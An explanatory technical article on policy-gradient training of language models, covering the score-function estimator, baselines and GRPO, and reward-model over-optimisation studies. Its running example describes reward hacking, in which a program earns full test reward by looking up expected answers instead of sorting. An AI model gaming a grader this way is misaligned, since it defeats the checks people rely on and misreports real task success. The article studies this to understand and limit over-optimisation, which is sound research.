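# Noisy graders, reward over-optimisation and the reliability of policy-gradient estimates

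## Graders, rewards and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its outputs a numerical score and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Developers of large language models first pretrain a model to predict text, usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and then apply reinforcement learning to answers the model generates. The scores come from a grader, which may be a neural network that predicts human judgements or ordinary software such as a compiler, a test suite or a clock. Graders make mistakes, and the harm a mistake does depends on how the training algorithm uses the score. Most current systems use a form of policy gradient, which estimates from sampled outputs how each of the model's parameters should change.

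The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. For a prompt $x$, it gives every possible output $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A rollout is one output that the trainer samples from the policy and passes to the grader, which returns a reward $R(x, y)$.

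Developers usually want something that no grader measures exactly. The true reward is the score that would measure exactly what they want, and the proxy reward is the score the grader gives instead. If the task is to write a sorting function, the true reward depends on whether the function sorts every list, while the proxy reward may depend on whether it passes a dozen tests. A program that looks up the expected answers to the tests earns the full proxy reward without sorting anything. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, as this program does. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

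### Kinds of grader

The reward model is the best-known learned grader. Developers can build one by adding a linear layer that outputs a single number to the fine-tuned language model, as *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. They then ask people to choose the better answer in each of many pairs and fit the network to those choices. The usual loss, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls the result a surrogate for expensive human labelling. It also describes the standard precaution against over-optimising the surrogate, which is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure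 of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

Other graders check an output by rule. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) lists the common cases: a program compares final answers or symbolic forms for mathematics, runs tests for code, and applies a parser to structured output. The reward is then usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A timer instead returns a measured runtime, which takes many values and varies from run to run. In a tournament, the reward depends on which other outputs a rollout is compared with, and a judge, often another language model, may decide each match.

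The same task can be graded by a rule or by a learned model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) scored mathematical answers either with a rule that checked correctness or with a reward model trained on the rule's judgements. The reward model therefore approximated the rule, but its scores were more finely graded and included any errors introduced by fitting.

### Which graders have a derivative

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through a computation to find how a small change in each earlier number would alter the final one. This works for a reward model because it computes its score from embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, through differentiable operations. Backpropagation can therefore find the direction in which a small change to each embedding would raise the score fastest.

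A compiler gives no gradient. It only accepts or rejects a program, and a verdict of 0 or 1 has no slope. There is also no intermediate program between one with a closing bracket and the same program without it. A timer's output is on a continuous scale, but it comes from running the program on a physical machine. No differentiable formula connects the program's text to its running time, so the chain rule can't be applied.

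If every step from the parameters to the reward is differentiable, one can compute a pathwise gradient by writing the random output as a smooth function of the parameters and some external noise, then differentiating the reward through that function. The review *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this method cannot be used when the cost, its general term for the quantity being averaged, has no derivative. Graders that use compilers or timers do not provide one, so they need an estimator that treats the grader as a black box.

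### The score-function estimator

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward $V(\theta)$, the average reward over the outputs the policy would produce. For one prompt,

$$V(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

If the grader may give the same output different rewards on different occasions, $R(x,y)$ here stands for their average. The gradient takes three lines:

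$$\nabla_\theta V = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

The first line holds because the parameters affect the probabilities of outputs and leave the reward of any given output alone. The second uses the rule for the derivative of a logarithm, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. The third recognises a sum weighted by probabilities as an expectation, which a trainer can approximate by sampling $N$ rollouts and averaging:

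$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x, y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Statisticians call the vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the score, which is unrelated to the grader's score. This vector points in the direction in parameter space that makes output $y$ more probable. The reward enters only as a number that multiplies the vector, so the formula does not depend on how the grader arrived at that number. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, stress that the reward need not even be continuous. Backpropagation still runs inside the policy, where it computes the score of each rollout.

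According to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, several groups derived this estimator independently in the 1960s, one of them while designing stable nuclear reactors. It is usually called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning, and *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) lists "likelihood ratio estimator" as a synonym. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true gradient of $V$.

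Language models are trained with the policy gradient even when the grader is a differentiable reward model, because text is discrete. The policy computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the sampler picks one, and the reward model receives only the chosen token's embedding. Asadulaev and colleagues locate the break in differentiability at this step. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen token unchanged and occasionally replaces it with a different one. The reward model's derivative with respect to the embedding therefore cannot be propagated back to the policy's parameters.

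Some researchers replace the sampled token with a blend of token embeddings, so that gradients can pass from the reward back to the model. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which draws a weighted mixture over the vocabulary. Lowering its temperature setting brings the mixture closer to a single token and reduces the gradient's bias, but raises its variance. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model continued film reviews in a positive tone. The best version of the method used hard tokens in the forward pass and the soft mixture only in the backward pass, and it reached a test reward of 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE. Without hard tokens in the forward pass, the method's gradient variance was 68, compared with 0.05 for REINFORCE, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general argument that relaxation lowers variance. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for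 Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the underlying compromise in diffusion language models, where earlier methods gave up either the reliability of the reward, by scoring blended inputs, or the accuracy of the gradient, by scoring one input and differentiating at another. All of these methods need a differentiable grader.

### Baselines, advantages and groups

The score-function estimator is noisy. It multiplies each score by a single number, the reward, and uses nothing else about the grader. If every output earned a reward of 100, the true gradient would be zero, because no change to the policy could alter the average reward. Yet each rollout would still contribute a large vector, and a finite sample of these vectors would not cancel exactly.

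Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise. The average score is zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

and so one can replace $R$ by $R - b$, for any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled output, without changing the expected gradient. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. With $b$ close to the average reward for the prompt, rollouts that beat the average become more probable and rollouts that fall short become less so.

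Estimating that average is a practical problem. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network for the purpose, typically as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

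$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of a token and adds a KL penalty.

The mean $\mu$ includes the rollout's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled output. This introduces only a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. Bay and Yearick show that $R_i - \mu$ equals $(G-1)/G$ times the advantage computed with the leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the other $G - 1$ rewards and is unbiased.

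Dividing by $\sigma$ gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, an effect that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls question-level difficulty bias. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division. In the large-group limit that Bay and Yearick analyse, a prompt with success rate $p$ has weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time gets about 2.3 times the weight of one it solves half the time. GRPO's average update over many prompts is therefore not quite the gradient of average reward, even with a perfect grader and unlimited samples.

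If all rewards in a group are equal, every $R_i - \mu$ is zero and the group contributes no reward gradient. This holds when all the rollouts are right as well as when all are wrong, and a KL penalty is then the only thing left that can move the policy. The formula for $\hat A_i$ gives zero divided by zero in this case, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the advantage comes out as zero. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update is exactly

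$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ of the $G$ rollouts passed and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the mean scores of those that passed and those that failed. The identity sets aside the limit on token probabilities and the KL penalty. The update contrasts passing with failing rollouts, and its size shrinks as the group approaches unanimity.

Silent groups are common. A prompt with success rate $p$ produces one with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight over the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset. Xu and Ding (2025) point out in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* that small groups also give a noisy baseline, because it is the mean of only a few rewards. They instead keep a running estimate of each prompt's success rate.

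### Direction, cosine and signal-to-noise ratio

The reward direction is $\nabla_\theta V$, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters. A small step along it raises the grader's average reward more than an equally long step in any other direction. It is a direction in the space of parameters, not in the space of activations that a model computes while it reads a text.

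To compare two directions $u$ and $v$, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The measure ignores length. It also has a direct meaning for training: a short step along $u$ raises the expected reward by $\cos(u, \nabla_\theta V)$ times what the same step along the reward direction would achieve.

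The signal-to-noise ratio describes the estimator as a whole. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, define it as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}\,\hat g \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - \mathbb{E}\,\hat g \rVert^2},$$

the squared length of the average estimate over the average squared distance from it. Averaging independent estimates raises the ratio in proportion to their number. With millions of parameters the noise lies almost at right angles to the signal, so the cosine between an unbiased estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}/(1+\mathrm{SNR})}$. At a ratio of 0.01 that comes to about 0.1. An unbiased estimate can thus point almost entirely the wrong way on any one occasion.

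In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots and compared gradient estimates computed from about 2,000 state–action pairs, the usual number, with a reference estimate computed from ten million. The cosine similarity between the two was low, fell further as training went on, and was sometimes zero or negative, yet the robots kept improving. Evidently a weak estimate can be good enough to train with, since the noise averages out over many steps.

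Noise matters more when inspecting a single gradient, because no later steps cancel it. *GradAlign* (2026) computed cosines between gradients from training problems and gradients from a validation set of competition mathematics, then repeated the calculation with fresh samples. The two sets of cosines correlated at only 0.30 with 32 samples per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. These figures come from one language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they suggest that the group sizes common in training are too small to support strong conclusions from one problem's gradient.

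### A worked example

In a simple example, the prompt asks for a sorting function and the policy can give only three outputs. Output A fails the tests, B is a correct function, and C looks up the expected answers. The policy has one parameter per output, and a softmax turns the parameters into probabilities, $\pi(k) = e^{\theta_k} / \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. The gradient is then $\partial V / \partial \theta_k = \pi(k)\,(R_k - V)$.

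| Output | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Gradient of expected proxy reward | Gradient of expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fails the tests | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| B, correct function | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| C, lookup table | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.06 |

The expected proxy reward is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the fifth column is the exact reward direction. Suppose that the trainer cannot see this column and samples four rollouts, A, B, A and A, with rewards 0, 1, 0 and 0. An output's score has 1 minus that output's probability in its own position and the negative of each other output's probability in the other positions. This gives (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) for A and (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) for B. Without a baseline, only the rollout of B contributes to the estimate, which is a quarter of B's score, (−0.125, 0.175, −0.05). This estimate lowers the parameter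 for C, even though the grader rewards C, because C was not sampled.

With the group mean of 0.25 as the baseline, the advantages are 0.75 for B and −0.25 for each A. The estimate becomes (−0.1875, 0.1875, 0), whose cosine with the exact reward direction is 0.92. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, 0.433, which gives (−0.433, 0.433, 0) and leaves the cosine unchanged.

A single draw proves little, but this case is small enough to calculate the signal-to-noise ratio exactly. For four rollouts, it is 1.1 without a baseline, 2.7 with the group mean, and 6.3 with the true expected reward of 0.5. The group mean does worse than the true expected reward because it is estimated from only four rewards. Liu's course notes, *Policy Gradients*, give the best constant baseline as an average of rewards weighted by the squared length of each score. This corrects Xu and Ding's claim that the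 expected reward is the baseline with the lowest variance. Here the best constant is 0.69, which raises the ratio to 10.3. On average, one in eight groups of four has equal rewards, so the group-mean baseline gives a gradient estimate of zero for that group.

### The grader's direction and the intended direction

A policy-gradient estimate can be wrong in two ways. It can differ from the direction that the grader rewards on average, and that direction can differ from the one the developers intended. Baselines, group sizes and signal-to-noise ratios concern the first kind of error, while the second depends on the rewards themselves.

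In the example, the gradients of proxy and true reward have a cosine of 0.77, but the grader's direction raises the parameter for the lookup table, while the intended direction lowers it. Sampling noise can hide this difference or exaggerate it. The group A, B, A, A contains no C, and its estimate has a cosine of 0.96 with the intended direction, higher than that of the exact proxy gradient. If the second rollout had been C, the four rewards would have been the same, but the estimate's cosine would have been 0.80 with the grader's direction and only 0.24 with the intended one. As the number of rollouts grows, the estimate's cosine approaches 1 with the grader's direction and 0.77 with the intended one. Adding a test that the lookup table fails would raise the second limit to 1, which further sampling cannot do.

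## Over-optimisation of learned reward models

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores become less reliable as the policy produces outputs less like the ones people compared. Using people to measure the resulting over-optimisation is expensive because they have to judge new outputs at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a second reward model in place of people.

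### The gold-model experiment

The stand-in, or "gold", model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as the true reward by definition. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from a language model and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

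They optimised the proxy score in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. PPO updates the policy itself. For both methods, they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL distance from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling this distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL distance under natural logarithms) when n is 1,000.

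Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance, and set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero. The gold reward then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and each proxy. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the gain from optimisation and $\beta$ the rate at which that gain erodes.

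The best-of-n formula has the stronger support. It was chosen from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning was chosen because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives tried, but its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start of training. No satisfactory formula was found for the proxy scores.

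These curves average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 sampled answers, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score (0.90) described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a passage about potholes with a gold score of 0.55.

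### Where the true reward peaks

Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the distance at which further optimisation starts to do harm. For best-of-n sampling,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\max} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

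(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the score peaks.) The coefficients below are illustrative and do not come from the experiments.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| β | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Distance d at the peak | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| KL distance at the peak, in nats | 4.0 | 54.6 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.00 | 1.48 |
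| Distance d at which the gain is gone | 4.0 | 20.1 |

The best-of-n peak corresponds to choosing among about 147 outputs. For reinforcement learning, the location of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so small errors in the fit shift it substantially. Raising $\beta$ by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.22, moves the peak from 54.6 nats to 31.6. If the true value were 0.22, a developer who relied on an estimate of 0.20 would overshoot the peak by 23 nats.

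### What moves the peak

Larger proxies delayed the fall. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted all the proxies, and larger proxies did better because they had a smaller $\beta$.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The number of different comparisons mattered more than the number of training steps. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not improve gold reward over one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 improved it substantially.

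The policy's size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

The same KL distance represented different amounts of optimisation in the two methods, with reinforcement learning needing a much larger distance than best-of-n sampling both to reach the peak gold reward and to pass it. Some changes to a policy increase the KL distance without affecting the gold or proxy reward, so the authors advise against using it to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when the authors plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

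Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy reward at a given KL distance but left its gold reward at that distance unchanged. The penalty acted much like early stopping, making training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL distance. This result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, and this implicit limit seemed to produce less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though the reason was unclear.

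The formula also gives an estimate of what developers gain by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. Suppose that they divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The final gold reward is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

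Retraining adds $\beta d \log k$ and leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it, and it must fail for large $k$, because each stage then falls in the region near zero that the formula doesn't describe.

### Noise that slows and errors that reverse

Not every error in a reward model makes the true reward fall. Suppose that the proxy score of an output is its gold score $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and that both have normal distributions with mean zero. Among outputs with proxy score $c$, the average gold score is

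$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true reward mainly to a different kind of error, which appears when the policy produces outputs outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training comparisons, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher even at lengths where extra length no longer improves them.

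The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. When people choose answers that merely look right, their labels also differ from what the developers want. The experiment cannot detect this difference because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they argue, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

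$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Their derivation treats the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that moves at most $K$ nats from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The gain is also limited by the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and don't distinguish the remaining responses from average ones. If $m$ of the compared responses suit the prompt, the policy can do no better than choose the best of them, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

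The theory explains why the gain in average true reward has a ceiling, but not why the average falls. The proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the average true reward. The average can fall only if the reward model extrapolates badly from its data.

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2% of the variance in this peak, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for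 the same proxy when the labels were noisy. The square root is therefore less certain than the general finding that returns to data diminish very quickly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%. They also reweighted sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy scores, an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and obtained similar fits. They did not train a policy, so the law remains untested for PPO or GRPO.

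### The gap between proxy and gold reward

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study the same idealised form of training. If a trainer maximises expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL distance, the best policy is known exactly:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $\log(\pi_r/\pi_0) = r/\lambda - \log Z$. Averaging this equation over $\pi_r$ and again over $\pi_0$, and subtracting the second average from the first, gives

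$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r \,\|\, \pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_r)\big].$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, both KL terms equal $\sigma^2/2\lambda^2$, and the identity reduces to a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This matches the older rule that reward grows with the square root of the KL distance. The rule can fail for other distributions, but the paper overstates the conflict by presenting the identity as disproving it.

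The same approach yields the cost of training on a proxy. Let $r^*$ be the gold reward, $\delta$ the proxy reward minus the gold reward, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ the best policies for gold and proxy at the same $\lambda$. The result of Monteiro Paes and colleagues can then take the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r^*] = -\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\big(r^*,\, e^{\delta/\lambda}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\delta/\lambda}\big]}.$$

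The loss is large when the outputs that the proxy overrates have low gold reward. If the error is independent of the gold reward, the covariance is zero and using the proxy does not reduce gold reward at the same $\lambda$, although the policy moves further in KL distance to reach it. Lowering $\lambda$ lets the policy move further and magnifies the largest errors, because $\delta/\lambda$ appears in an exponent. The paper also bounds the loss by a constant times the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the starting policy's outputs. This bound gives limited reassurance, because the constant depends on $\lambda$ and an average over the starting policy gives little weight to rare outputs that training may later favour. The paper leaves systematic biases in reward models to future work.

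They also compared real algorithms with the best attainable reward at each KL distance, on a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-n sampling came close to this limit throughout, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after an extensive hyperparameter search. This agrees with the earlier observation that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance for the same gain.

### Training without a separate reward model

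Some methods fit the policy directly to human comparisons, without training a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting policy. The logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and under the starting policy serves as an implicit reward.

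Over-optimisation persists under these methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The win rate, the share of summaries that the language model GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries, rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, runs with a weak constraint on KL distance often peaked after the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues and a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form, both fitted the win rates well, so the data support a rise and fall but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

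The policy's size mattered more here than in the gold-model experiment. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest hardly over-optimised when trained with IPO. The two findings are compatible because in direct methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to a loss function that leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the starting policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one preferring the second to the first. Any policy that gives the first two answers equal probability minimises the DPO loss. This includes a policy that splits its probability evenly between them and one that puts nearly all of it on the third answer, which appears in neither comparison.

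### The angle between proxy and true reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation of why the true reward first rises and then falls. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of frequencies. The occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. They project the true and proxy rewards onto the directions in which the frequencies can change, and measure the angle $\theta$ between the two projections. An angle of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

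Optimisation that starts inside the polytope can follow the proxy's direction exactly, and the true reward also increases as long as $\theta$ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a face, where some frequency has fallen to zero, and continues along the face in whichever direction still increases the proxy. The true reward may decrease in this new direction. The path turns again at each further face, and the true reward may start to decrease after any of these turns. After every turn, the proxy also increases less per unit of distance.

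The sorting example from the previous section shows this on a small scale. With one prompt and three outputs, the polytope is the triangle of possible probabilities for A (fails the tests), B (correct function) and C (lookup table). Suppose the grader gives C a reward of 1.2 because it scores short programs slightly higher, while A and B still receive 0 and 1. The angle between proxy and true reward is 69 degrees. From the starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, steepest ascent on the proxy moves probability from A to both B and C until A reaches zero at (0, 0.48, 0.52). The true reward, which equals the probability of B, rises from 0.30 to 0.48 during this phase. After that, the proxy reward can increase only if probability moves from B to C, so further ascent reduces the true reward to zero.

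Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for the case in which the developer does not know the true reward but knows that it lies within $\theta$ of the proxy. A step is certain not to reduce the true reward only if it lies within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy's direction. The cosine of $90° - \theta$ is $\sin\theta$, so training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in expected proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved in occupancy space}} < \sin\theta\;\lVert r_{\text{proxy}} \rVert,$$

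where $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the projected proxy reward. (The paper's pseudocode appears to have the inequality reversed, but its corollary gives this version.) In the example the threshold is 0.85. The first segment gains 0.91 per unit of distance and the second only 0.14, so the rule stops at the corner between them, exactly where the true reward peaks.

The rule is cautious, so it can stop while the true reward could still rise. If the grader gave the lookup table 0.8 instead of 1.2, the second segment would lead towards the correct function and the true reward would climb to 1. The rule would still stop at the first face, where the true reward is 0.63, because continuing would lower some other reward at the same angle from the proxy.

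In experiments on small artificial environments, such as grids and random state graphs, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a valid upper bound on $\theta$. Setting this bound too high only stops training sooner, but setting it too low removes the guarantee. For a language model, the occupancy measure covers an enormous number of possible texts, and estimating it from rollouts would take a lot of compute and give noisy results.

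### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The angle does not measure how fast the policy learns. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that accuracy alone does not predict how well training will go. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the current policy's outputs for a prompt.

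If this variance is low, the objective is nearly flat. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes the lower bound on training time ten times longer. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient, so a small gradient cannot grow quickly after a few steps.

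Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. The model may rank every output correctly and still give almost the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, with large differences only for outputs that hardly ever occur. For the same reason, a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

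The idea was tested on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, again with a strong reward model as the true reward. Five proxies were trained on different mixtures of comparisons, and a sixth was built by compressing the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale. The compressed proxy was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on a proxy with a variance of 0.63 and an accuracy of 66% on the policy's own outputs. For the first two or so passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

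After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, and the paper does not claim that accuracy is harmful in general. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In a further experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy, but true reward did not rise correspondingly because that model was inaccurate.

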